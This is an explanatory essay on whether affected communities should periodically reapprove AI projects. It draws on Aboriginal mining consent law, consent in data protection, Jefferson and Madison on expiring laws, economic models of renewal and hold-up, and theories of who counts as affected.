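# Recurring Reauthorization of AI Projects by Affected Communities

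## What recurring reauthorization means

Recurring reauthorization is a rule that a project must stop or shrink unless the people it affects approve it again, at set times or after set events. Under one-time approval, by contrast, permission given at the start lasts for the life of the project. Repeated approval has a history in mining, medical research and product development, and some writers on AI governance now want to adopt it.

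Mining on Aboriginal land in Australia's Northern Territory has been subject to both one-time and repeated consent. Under the Australian Parliament's *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976*, a company that wanted to mine gold there needed consent from the Land Council, the statutory body that acts for the Aboriginal owners, before it could explore, and normally needed consent again before it could mine. It could skip the second consent only if the council had already considered its plans for extracting whatever it found, and the mine substantially matched those plans. The federal government could override a refusal by proclaiming that the national interest required the project.

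In 1987 Parliament merged the two decisions into one. Owners who agree to exploration can no longer refuse the mine, as O’Faircheallaigh (1995) explains in *Mineral development agreements negotiated by Aboriginal communities in the 1990s*. They can only negotiate its terms, with binding arbitration if negotiations fail. The Northern Land Council thought this left owners in an "invidious and indeed ridiculous position", because they had to approve a mine before anybody could describe it and gave up their main bargaining leverage before negotiating its terms. The council hoped to keep signing two-step agreements with willing companies, but the Territory government successfully challenged one in court. Owners still have only the single decision, which the Central Land Council calls a weighty one in *Making mining agreements*. It lists a secure and lasting right to the land among the companies'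 gains.

### The five parts of a gate

Recurring reauthorization is a series of gates, which are points that a project may not pass without a decision by someone entitled to refuse. A description of a gate should state who decides, what they decide on, when they decide, what information they have, and what happens if nobody decides. The table gives these details for mineral exploration on Aboriginal land today, according to the Environmental Defenders Office, an Australian legal centre.

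| Part of the gate | Exploration on Aboriginal land |
|---|---|
| Who decides | The traditional owners as a group. The Land Council may consent only if satisfied that they understand the terms and agree to them |
| On what | The exploration programme and its terms and, in effect, any mine that follows |
| When | Once, in a negotiating period of 22 months that starts on 1 January after the application and can run longer |
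| On what information | A comprehensive written proposal, and at least one meeting where the company may explain it |
| If nobody decides | The company loses its permission to negotiate |

In a community gate, an affected community makes the decision. This is a group whose interests the project affects, that outsiders can identify, and that can reach a decision through some procedure. The owners of a stretch of desert fit this definition more easily than the users of a chatbot.

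The "when" may be a set date or a trigger, meaning an event such as a change of plan or an accident that forces a new decision before the next scheduled one. This part determines whether a gate is recurring. The Territory's rule specifies all five parts but is still a one-time approval, because the owners decide only once.

That single decision's greatest weakness is the information it rests on. The Australian Parliament's *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment Act (No. 3) 1987* required the company to give the council a map, the exploration techniques, the likely effects on the environment, the largest number of people it would bring onto the land, its water needs, its costs and its plans for rehabilitation. The company also had to describe "as fully as practicable" how it would recover any minerals, but it could not say much about this before anyone had found them.

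The lapse rule determines what happens to the project if no decision arrives by the due date, and it can reverse the outcome. Under the 1987 amendment, a Land Council that had neither consented nor refused when the negotiating period ended counted as having consented. Under the present rule, failing to decide in time ends the company's application. An overworked or divided council that missed the deadline would therefore have let the project in under the first rule and kept it out under the second, even if no owner had changed their mind. Both kinds of rule still exist in the Territory. According to the Environmental Defenders Office, a landowner who does not answer a request for preliminary exploration, the stage before a licence, counts as agreeing after two months.

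### Consultation, withdrawal, licence renewal and social licence

Consultation means asking people for their views while remaining free to disregard them. Consent means that a project may not go ahead unless they agree. The 1976 Act used both in one section: the traditional owners had to consent as a group, while other Aboriginal communities that a mine might affect were entitled only to an adequate chance to express a view. AI companies mostly offer consultation. OpenAI, for instance, has promised to keep meeting residents near a large data centre planned in Ohio and to report each year on local hiring, community investment, water and energy. The centre will be built in stages, but neither the meetings nor the reports let residents refuse the next stage. The essay *stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 projects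 that invited the public to take part in AI development. The great majority consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, similarly criticises data centre companies for collecting residents' concerns while keeping the power to decide.

An individual's right to withdraw is binding, but it differs from a community's right to reauthorize a project. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) sets out controls for people who license their likeness to AI companies. A person can narrow or revoke the permission, and the system should then block any new request to use their likeness. The company can keep using everyone else's likeness. A community's decision covers the whole project and every member, including those who voted the other way, so it needs a procedure that an individual's withdrawal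 does not.

Like recurring reauthorization, licence renewal requires a new decision at the end of each term, but a regulator makes it instead of the affected community. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a power reactor for up to 40 years and can then renew the licence for up to 20 more. People who live near the reactor can comment and request a hearing, but the commission decides by applying legal safety standards. In that process, a town's dislike of a safe reactor would not be grounds for closing it.

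Social licence is the hardest of these ideas to define and the most often mistaken for consent. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, defines it as the extent to which local communities and other stakeholders approve of a project or company. Many papers credit the phrase to Jim Cooney in March 1997, and others to Henson Moore, who used it in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996. Vanclay wrote to Moore, who denied inventing it, and then found earlier uses in a doctoral thesis examined in November 1995 and in an Australian bank chief's remarks of August 1996. The phrase most likely came from British and North American discussions of corporate responsibility in the early 1990s. It was an industry expression that companies used to describe their own standing. When managers at the Canadian forestry firm MacMillan Bloedel looked for a definition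 in the late 1990s, they found none and made up their own, "meeting social expectations beyond the law". Vanclay concedes that the meaning has drifted and that some people misuse the term, but defends it as a way to understand how neighbours experience a project.

Social licence may well be a useful description, but it lacks nearly every part of a gate, since it has no named decision-maker, date or lapse rule. A company finds out that it has lost its social licence when permits stall and lawsuits arrive. The difference was visible in November 2026, when voters in 25 US localities passed measures against data centres. Two days later OpenAI published a "National Community Compact", pledging to pay for the power and grid equipment of the campuses it owns and operates, and to post financial guarantees so that other customers would not bear the cost of a cancelled project. Gioino (2026), in *The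 midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, reads this as an attempt to win back a social licence. On the same election day Grove City, Ohio, voted by 55% to 45% to require a public vote on any project above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The required vote is a gate, and it would become a recurring one if residents voted again while the project ran.

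### Four practices to learn from

Under the standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), Indigenous peoples decide collectively on projects affecting their lands, before the projects begin and without pressure. IHRB's *What is Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)?* (2022) stresses that a people may reconsider if the activity changes or new information emerges, and may agree to one phase and refuse another. This is more than the Northern Territory's single decision allows. FPIC is the best guide to who decides, because it leaves the decision to the community's own customary procedures.

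Community-based participatory research (CBPR) is research in which the community under study shares control of the questions, methods, data and publication. Its main lesson for reauthorization is about information. People who helped frame a study and who hold its data can judge whether it should continue without relying on the sponsor's summary.

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects. The IRB periodically re-examines studies it has already approved, a process called continuing review, and researchers must stop if their approval expires. Continuing review is therefore relevant to recurring reauthorization mainly for its timing and its rule on expired approvals, although the committee makes the decision rather than the affected community.

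Stage-gate is a management method, common in product development, that divides a project into stages and requires a decision to continue or stop before each. The firm's own managers make these decisions. The method offers a way to divide a long project into parts that people can judge separately, and to determine what evidence to require for each.

### What a frontier lab does, and what it can undo

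Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their work follows a rough order, though the steps overlap and repeat with each new model.

The lab, or a company building for it, first secures land, power and water for data centres and fills them with chips. Cancelling before construction costs comparatively little. Later, the owner can still switch the site off or sell it, but cannot recover the water and fuel already used or much of the money spent. The Ohio votes affected projects both before and during construction. Gioino reports that in Hubbard the mayor pronounced a proposed 300-megawatt centre dead after voters passed a ban, while in Trenton Amazon Web Services was already building a 250-megawatt centre when voters passed a ban there.

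The lab also gathers text, images, code and recordings to train on. It takes this data from the web, licenses it from publishers or pays people to produce it. The lab can delete a document it has not yet used. Once a model has trained on the document, however, deleting the file does not remove its influence on the model, because training spreads what the model learns across billions of numerical settings, called weights. The sure way to remove that influence is to train the model again without the document, which costs roughly as much as the original training.

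Training adjusts those weights over weeks or months, first on the raw data and then on tasks where the lab scores the model's answers. A lab can halt a run at any point and erase the result, but it cannot recover the computing time, and its engineers will remember what they learned.

Developers often start using a model internally well before the public hears of it. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Switching the model off is simple, but finding and removing everything it contributed to is harder, especially when a later model has learned from its output.

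A lab that runs a model on its own computers and sells access can later withdraw it, though doing so annoys customers who have built on it. Withdrawal is impossible once a lab publishes the weights, because anyone may keep a copy. In either case, the lab cannot reverse what users have already done with the model.

Labs update an AI product for as long as it is in use, and they can usually restore an earlier version if they kept one. It is difficult to decide which updates matter enough to require reauthorization. According to the essay on the OECD site, AI systems are never finished, and someone has to make a decision each time a system is given new data, modified or deployed more widely. If no update prompts reauthorization, a community's approval can end up applying only to a version that is no longer in use.

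A refusal therefore achieves most just before a lab does something it cannot undo: breaking ground, training on a body of data, or publishing weights. At those points the community also knows little about what will follow, which is the problem the Northern Land Council complained of. At a later reauthorization the community can draw on experience, but a refusal can prevent less.

### No lab faces such a gate today

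No known law, contract or company charter gives an affected community a recurring power to stop a frontier lab from training or releasing models. The best support is *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses current AI governance and finds that affected people have no way to contest the labs' decisions to deploy. The labs write their own safety commitments, define the risks and choose the tests, though several have delayed or restricted a model because of the results. The assessment covers voluntary commitments but not every private contract, so an obscure exception is possible.

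Three papers propose ways to give the public a continuing role in governing AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) holds that democratic control includes the ability to revoke consent after launch, but it designs only a channel for reporting problems, with no power of refusal. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) draws on workshops whose participants wanted the communities that bear the consequences to hold decision rights, and it proposes community review across five stages, from framing a system to maintaining it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes an arrangement that would bind a model to rules the public adopts, and later renews or amends, through public procedures.

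*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) sets out the most detailed timetable. Every two years, a council of 100 randomly selected Americans would keep, amend or replace three approved "constitutions", documents setting out the values a model should follow. A federal testing centre could recall the council early if capabilities outpaced the rules, which is a trigger in the sense used here. But the council would decide how models behave, not whether a project continues, and a lab could ignore it by giving up federal contracts.

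The case for recurring reauthorization of frontier AI therefore rests largely on analogy with projects such as mines and clinical trials. The analogy is weakest when it comes to identifying who is affected, because a mine has neighbours and a trial has a list of subjects, but a model used on every continent has neither.

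## When approval should have to be renewed

The argument for renewal is that consent covers only what people understood when they gave it. Over time, the project, what is known about it, and the people who live with it all change. After enough change, the old consent no longer covers the project, and the developer has to ask again. Each step of this argument holds in some cases and fails in others, and the failures affect how to design a renewal requirement.

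### Consent covers what people understood

This premise appears in its strictest form in data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version, a company that relies on consent to use personal data must state its purposes, and the person must agree by a deliberate act. *What is valid consent?*, from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of someone who drops a business card into a coffee shop's prize draw. That person has agreed to the draw but not to marketing. The ICO rejects the idea of "evolving" consent, so a company that relied on consent and later finds a new purpose must ask again or find another legal basis, even if the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

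Generative AI makes purposes much harder to state. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) describe a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could also produce the actor's voice endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. They conclude that informed consent to such a system becomes impossible because nobody can foresee everything it will produce.

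That conclusion goes too far, because people often consent to things they cannot foresee in detail. A patient agrees to surgery knowing that the surgeon may find something unexpected, and the ICO lets scientists ask for consent to a general area of research when they cannot yet specify their purposes. Both the patient and the research volunteer understand the range of things that may happen, and their consent covers that range. The voice actor's consent stops at audiobooks because the company described only audiobooks. A community can therefore approve an uncertain project once, provided that somebody can describe the range of things that may happen. Traditional owners in the Northern Territory get no such description when they must accept or refuse a mine before anyone has found the ore.

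### The project, the evidence and the population change

Changes in the project are the easiest to observe. *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) calls one-time consent a poor fit for health data because data flows, the organisations handling the data and their purposes keep changing. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that each update to an AI model moves it further from what people originally agreed to. Renewal should therefore depend more on such changes than on a fixed date. A renewal scheduled at two years comes 21 months late if a company finds a new purpose in the third month, and it makes people repeat themselves if nothing has changed.

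A project can also stay the same while people learn that it is harmful. Sudden evidence, such as an accident, can trigger a review. Other evidence builds up so slowly that no single finding seems alarming. A fixed renewal date is useful in these cases because it requires someone to review the whole record, even if nobody has complained.

Finally, the people change. Jefferson based a theory of expiry on this fact in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter dated 6 September 1789. He began from the claim that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the land but may not burden later ones. If a man could charge his land with debts that outlasted him, he could use up its produce for generations to come, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same limit must apply to a nation, because its rights are only the sum of its members'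 rights.

Jefferson then calculated how long a generation lasts. Using a table of 23,994 deaths by the French naturalist Buffon, he estimated that half of the people over 21 alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. By then, most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be gone. He concluded that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He wanted national debts to become void after the same term, partly because lenders would then be slower to finance wars.

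The method works for a modern project if one changes the numbers to include people who move away as well as those who die. If a tenth of the remaining voters move away each year, half of those who approved a data centre will be gone in under seven years. This turnover shows that many current residents never agreed to the data centre, but not that they object to it. People who moved in after it was built could have taken it into account, though children who grew up beside it could not.

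### Expiry or a power to repeal

If a community's approval expires, the developer has to organise the vote to renew it, and the developer wants the project to continue and usually has more money. The end of the old consent does not by itself mean that the project must stop until a new vote, because the community could instead keep a standing power to cancel, with its silence counting as approval. Jefferson considered the same alternative for laws and argued that a power of repeal would be equivalent to a time limit only if a majority could always get its way fairly. In practice, he wrote, "the people cannot assemble themselves", their representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribes corrupt them. He concluded that a law with a time limit is easier to control than one that somebody must repeal.

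In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790), Madison replied that the obstacles that prevent a majority from repealing a bad law can also prevent it from renewing a good one, and that the result could be anarchy.

His other objections differed for constitutions, debts and ordinary laws. A constitution that needed regular re-enactment would lose the respect that comes with age, create factions around each revision, and risk an interregnum, a period in which no government has authority. The living inherit improvements as well as debts, so fairness requires only that the debts handed down do not exceed the benefits. A war to repel an invader, for example, benefits people not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to pay for it. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire with them unless the legislature acted in time. Property would lose value as the date approached,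 people would have less reason to work steadily, and the shrewdest would profit at everyone else's expense.

Madison thought the only solution was tacit assent, which people give by not objecting. He thought majority rule itself depended on it, because nobody born into a society has voted for the rule that the majority binds the minority. Without tacit assent, each new adult would have to accept that rule explicitly, or society would have to reapprove every law unanimously.

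Much of this argument is weaker when only a single project's approval expires. If a mine's approval lapses, property and contract law remain in force, so only the mine loses its authority. The gap would be more dangerous if a hospital relied on the expiring system to admit patients. Faction remains a real risk, because a recurring vote gives both sides a reason to stay organised. The point about inherited improvements also applies to a town that has already spent a developer's taxes on its schools, and the worry about investment applies almost in full. Madison himself granted that expiry might be useful in particular cases, and wanted the principle kept in view as "a salutary curb" on unjust burdens.

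Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent under EU data protection law, according to *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. Yet companies rarely ask again after a user has registered, so one click can amount to permanent consent. In 2016 the legal scholar Bart Custers proposed giving consent an expiry date. *The role of consent in an algorithmic society* (Custers, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2022) restates the proposal, under which the law would set an end date and a company that wanted to keep using the data would have to obtain consent again. The UK has no fixed limit, but its data protection regulator, the ICO, considers consent "likely to degrade over time". The ICO suggests refreshing it every two years if in doubt, according to *UK General Data Protection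 Regulation (UK GDPR)*, a guide on Northern Ireland's official business advice site.

Custers and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent at most 90 seconds, on average, on a privacy statement that takes 10 to 15 minutes to read. Expiry dates would add requests, and the more requests people receive, the less attention they give each one. A collective decision could reduce the burden, because a small group would do the reading for everyone else. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", randomly selected panels that resemble the wider population, hear from the different sides, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. The proposal is a speculative design, and the paper leaves trials to future research.

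### What a second vote is worth to the community

A worked example shows what renewal can add. Suppose that a project has a 0.3 probability of being harmful. The community gains 10 if the project is benign and loses 40 if it is harmful, in whatever unit its members use to compare outcomes. If they vote only once, before anyone knows which kind of project it is, approval is worth on average:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5

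They should refuse, which leaves them with 0, even though the project would have been good for them seven times in ten.

Now suppose that the developer can run a small first phase. It costs the community 1 in disruption and reveals the truth, and a second vote follows. The community lets the benign project continue and stops the harmful one:

0.7 × 10 − 1 = +6

The second vote has turned a refusal into a conditional yes, so the developer may benefit from it too.

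Real trials make mistakes. Suppose that the first phase catches 80% of harmful projects and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones. The community now loses some good projects and lets through some bad ones:

0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 40 − 1 = +2.9

This is less than half the value of a perfect trial, but still better than refusing.

In economics, option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to a firm deciding whether to adopt AI. The firm can pay the full cost at once, wait, or run a limited pilot and commit only if the results justify it. Because the full cost is irreversible and the payoff uncertain, the firm should usually require more than a barely positive expected profit before committing. A community deciding on a project is in a similar position, but it risks its land or health rather than money.

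The calculation assumes that the community can stop the project after the first phase. If the first phase commits the community to the whole outcome, good or bad, the second vote changes nothing. The community gets the original −5 and loses another 1 in the first phase, for a total of −6, so it should refuse at the outset. Even a pilot can be irreversible. If a lab gave a model's weights to a thousand outside researchers, the trial would be small by number of users, but the lab could not undo it.

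### What renewal costs the developer

Suppose a developer spends 100 to build a project and can then earn 30 a year for five years. The first year's income is certain, and the community grants each yearly renewal with probability *q*. The developer must win four renewals in a row to earn anything in the fifth year, so its expected income is 30 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + *q*⁴). The table leaves out interest.

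| Chance of each renewal | Length of term | Expected income | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One year | 150 | 50 |
| 0.9 | One year | 123 | 23 |
| 0.8 | One year | 101 | 1 |
| 0.75 | One year | 92 | −8 |
| 0.75 | Two years | 122 | 22 |

If a community has a 90% chance of voting yes, the risk of a no vote cuts the developer's expected profit by more than half. If the chance is below about 80%, the developer should not build. A lab would also have to consider rivals that face no such vote.

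So far the community refuses only for good reasons, but it might also refuse, or threaten to, for money. Shotts (2015) defines hold-up as a situation in which one party makes an investment specific to a relationship and another can then take part or all of the return. Suppose residents demand 15 a year for each of the four renewals. Once the developer has built the project, it will pay, because it keeps 90 in total if it does and only 30 if it closes after the first year. But 90 is less than the 100 it spent, so a developer that expected the demand would never have built, and the residents would have received nothing. In this example, any demand above 12.5 a year has that effect.

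The economist Raymond Vernon described the same pattern between multinational companies and governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and called it an obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain the reasoning in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004). Before it invests, a company can go elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine, it cannot move it. The government can then raise taxes, add conditions or seize the property, particularly if profits are higher than either side expected.

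The theory fit the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s, but even then some companies could defend themselves better than others. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got no compensation. In manufacturing, especially high technology, the terms seldom shifted against the company. The Mexican government had most power over foreign carmakers before they entered the market. The carmakers gained power once local firms depended on them and the government hoped for more of their technology.

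Both patterns could occur in AI. A data centre resembles Vernon's mine, because its owner has already paid for the building and cannot move it. A model that a community uses every day, and that a lab keeps improving, looks more like the Mexican car industry. The danger in that case is that people come to depend on the model so much that they always vote to renew it.

Three remedies can limit hold-up:

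- **Fixed grounds for refusal.** The parties agree at the start which findings would justify stopping, such as water use above a set limit. Residents can no longer refuse merely to raise the price, and the developer can improve its chances by behaving well. If this raised the chance of each yearly renewal from 0.75 to 0.9, it would add 31 to expected income. The drawback is that nobody can list a harm that nobody has thought of, which was the trouble with one-time approval.
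- **Longer terms.** In the example, two-year terms at 0.75 are worth almost as much to the developer as yearly terms at 0.9. But a harm that appears just after a vote can continue for nearly two years unless a trigger brings the next decision forward.
- **Compensation.** The developer recovers the part of its investment that it has not yet earned back. If the refund starts at 100 and falls by 20 a year, a refusal after the first year pays 80. With the 30 already earned, the developer ends with 110 and loses nothing. If the residents have to find the 80 themselves, however, they may be unable to afford a refusal, so a levy on developers or an insurance fund is a better source. The refund should also exclude refusals that the developer brought on by breaking its promises.

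Shotts cautions that the usual contractual solutions are hard to apply to national governments, which have sovereign power and are often run by people with short time horizons. A town council is usually easier to hold to an agreement because it answers to courts it does not control.

### A test for when renewal is worth its cost

Renewal is worth the effort when people are seriously uncertain about a project, new information will arrive before the next vote, and the project can still be stopped. The community's example gives a rough idea of how strongly each condition must hold.

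If a perfect first phase costs 1, the second vote is worth having when the probability of harm is between 2.5% and 90%. Below that range the community does better to approve once and skip the first phase, and above it the community should refuse. The range is wide because the first phase costs little compared with a possible loss of 40. If it cost 5, the range would shrink to 12.5–50%.

The information must also be accurate enough for the community to benefit. At the original odds, a trial that wrongly flags 10% of benign projects has to catch more than 56% of harmful ones. Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that if regulators learn about harms from real use, delaying AI also delays that learning, which generally favours faster adoption. The community would then learn nothing by refusing a project at the start. But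 some side effects take years to appear however widely people use a technology, and in those cases residents who vote every year would decide several times on the same evidence.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses both kinds of learning together. In its model, a firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. The regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows, by capping how far the technology may grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may grow the technology more slowly without penalty, which leaves less to regret if bad news arrives. For a gate, this suggests that residents should approve a project at a given size and consider a larger one at the next vote. However, the model includes no up-front investment, so it cannot show whether a developer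 would still build under such a cap.

The hardest condition to meet is that stopping the project must still prevent harm. Even if the first phase always reveals whether a project is harmful, it is worth nothing to the community if half of a harmful project's damage happens before the second vote. With the imperfect trial, the gain disappears once about 30% of the damage is done. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the Gans study, attaches the same condition to Gans's case for speed, because lessons from real use are worth much less if nobody can undo the rollout.

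The ICO similarly advises organisations not to rely on consent for research data if they could not fully act on a withdrawal. By that standard, a community should vote on the use of its data before a lab trains on it, and recurring votes make most sense for a service that the lab can still switch off.

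## Who counts as affected, and who answers for them

An AI model has no obvious neighbours, so deciding who votes on its renewal depends on what entitles a person to a say. Political philosophers have disputed that question for decades.

### Affected by a decision, or bound by it

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern form, thought it was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed problems with it. A city's schools and its zoning affect different people, so each issue might need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A friend in Latin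 America had told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections. Dahl was writing about governments, but many later theorists extend the principle to companies, as requiring a lab to seek reauthorization from affected communities would.

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle of giving everyone affected a vote, followed consistently, includes nearly everyone. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) restates the argument. Whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, the electorate must include everyone whom any possible outcome would probably affect. The choice of what to vote on also affects who is included. If a town votes only on the height of a data centre and not on its water use, it excludes people downstream. The electorate must therefore include everyone who would probably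 be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which is almost everyone in the world.

Goodin accepts this conclusion as an ideal but grants that a single global democracy may be politically impossible. He thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with no interest in the result would vote at random and cancel one another out. That assumes people vote only on their interests, which is a poor assumption for AI because many people who live far from any data centre hold firm views about the technology.

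The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to those whom a decision binds. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, distinguishes a reading on which a decision binds people by threatening them with sanctions from one on which it binds them by issuing commands that claim authority over them. On either reading, a lab binds few people beyond its staff, contractors and the customers who accept its terms, so a neighbour whose well runs low would have no say. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of this principle needs the all-affected principle to supplement it.

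Valentini doubts that either one can settle who decides. A rejected suitor is deeply affected by someone else's choice of spouse but has no claim to a vote on it, and job applicants have no claim to a vote on whom a university hires. Valentini would instead ask what values a practice serves and which division of power serves them best in the circumstances. That approach is more useful for designing a gate. If the gate exists to stop a project from imposing serious harm on people who never accepted it, the voters should be the people whose health, homes or livelihoods are at risk, not everyone with an interest in the outcome.

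### Weighting votes by what people stand to lose

Some of those people risk far more than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. They measure stakes by the decision's effect on a person's life as a whole, so people don't get extra votes for feeling strongly.

Suppose a data centre would do 40 units of harm to each of 100 nearby households and bring 2 units of benefit to each of 900 others. With one vote per household, the project passes by 900 to 100, although it does 4,000 units of harm and only 1,800 of benefit. If votes are weighted by stake, it fails by 4,000 to 1,800. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove more generally that if everyone votes according to their interests, properly weighted majorities rank the options exactly as a chosen measure of social good would.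 This holds even for measures that give priority to the worst off.

Somebody must measure the stakes before the vote, but anyone who could do so accurately would already know which option was better. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves describe the principle as a general guide, not a method ready for use.

Scholars also disagree about how to weight votes. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, would set the weight of each person's vote separately for each decision. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect them, partly so that people with more property do not get more votes. Under separate weighting, an investor with data centres in ten towns might claim a vote in all ten. Angell and Huseby reply that a large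 sum of money is not the same as a strong interest, and that a poor community's loss of a site central to its way of life can outweigh a billionaire's loss. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

A gate can use the idea without the measurement by requiring majorities both in the whole town and among households within a set distance of the site. The cutoff will be arbitrary for households near it, but residents can check which side they live on.

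### Six groups that a frontier lab affects

A community can use a gate only if someone can list its members, some person or body can legitimately speak for them, and the members can hold a vote. The groups a frontier lab affects differ greatly on all three.

| Group | List of members | Legitimate representative | Workable vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents near data centres | Electoral roll | Local council | Yes |
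| Data workers | Payrolls, mostly held by contractors | A union, where one exists | Yes, with a secret ballot |
| People whose writing or images were used | Only for licensed or commissioned work | Unions and guilds, for their own members | For a defined collection |
| Users | Accounts, some shared or duplicated | None | Easy to hold, easy to skew |
| Workers whose jobs change | None | Unions for some, legislatures for the rest | Within one workplace or occupation |
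| Everyone exposed to a catastrophic accident | All of humanity | Governments, very unevenly | None worldwide |

Among affected groups, residents near data centres are most like the neighbours of a mine, and some towns already vote on data centre projects. Where the land belongs to an Indigenous people, its own institutions should decide instead of the town's. Municipal boundaries match the harm only roughly, because people in the next county may share the aquifer or power grid.

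Data workers label images, write sample answers and rate what a model produces. Someone pays them, so a list of them exists, but often neither the public nor the workers can see it. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, found that most accounts of this rating work give no detail on who the raters were or how companies recruited them. A ballot would be simple to run, but a contractor can move the work to another country after a refusal. A vote on pay and conditions would therefore probably need to bind the lab as well as the contractor.

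A list of the people whose work went into the training data exists only where the lab licensed or commissioned the material. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a union such as the NewsGuild, which represents media workers, could pool its members' copyright claims and negotiate one licence with payment over time. UbuntuAI, an exploratory project, applies a similar idea to African artists, who would help build a collection of their work that companies could license. If such a licence expired and needed renewal, use of the collection would have to be reauthorized each time. Neither scheme would cover ordinary forum users, such as someone who posted recipes in 2009.

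The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (2025), a report written with the French development agency, proposes "social licensing" for communities in low- and middle-income countries, which often have little control over how others reuse their data. A community decides which reuses it accepts, records them in an agreement and has someone enforce it. The report supplies a questionnaire for the discussions, sample legal clauses and worked scenarios. This is firmer than the social licence that companies claim to have, because the community's terms are in writing. The GovLab describes it as a continuing process that replaces one-time consent. But the report concentrates on the first two steps and only suggests ways to enforce the agreement, such as regulation, community oversight and data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it came from. It recommends pilots in several sectors.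 Adding a renewal date to the contract, and a rule that permission lapses without renewal, would let a community stop further reuse, though only of data that a lab has not yet trained on.

Users are the easiest group to reach and have the weakest claim to a veto. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and OpenAI could ask them all a question within a week. But heavy users would answer most often, people who refuse to use the product would have no vote, and a rival could open accounts to sway the result. Dissatisfied users can also leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider exit a fair substitute for a vote in large anonymous groups if the decision does not have to reflect people's interests in much detail. This reasoning applies better to someone who dislikes a chatbot's tone than to someone whose employer requires them to use it.

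No one can list in advance the workers whose jobs will change, and even afterwards economists may be unable to tell whether a particular person lost a job because of AI or a weak economy. A union can decide for the staff of one hospital or newspaper, but only a legislature represents graduates whom firms never hired.

A catastrophic accident, such as the release of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, could harm anybody. The affected community is then all of humanity, including people not yet born. Goodin proposes guardians for future people, like those who act for underage heirs. Guardians need to understand the interests they protect and be willing to put those interests ahead of their own, which is harder to ensure for people further in the future.

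### Choosing the people who decide

An existing government has an electoral roll, courts and the power to shut a project down. But its elections combine many issues in one vote, so a citizen who opposes a lab may still re-elect the politicians who favour it. People abroad have no vote, while the government that hosts the lab collects taxes from it.

A board elected for the purpose would answer for only one subject. The likely problem is low turnout, which lets a well-funded side win cheaply, and the lab would have the most money to campaign. Still, a process can work when few people take part. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how residents of Porto Alegre in Brazil decided on more than a tenth of the city's budget each year. About 14,000 people took part, roughly 1% of the population. They negotiated priorities in open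 assemblies and then monitored how the city carried out the previous year's decisions, and corruption fell. The chapter infers that everyone should help to govern AI because everyone will feel its effects. But a worldwide vote on a lab would lack the fixed budget, known population and city government willing to accept the results that Porto Alegre had.

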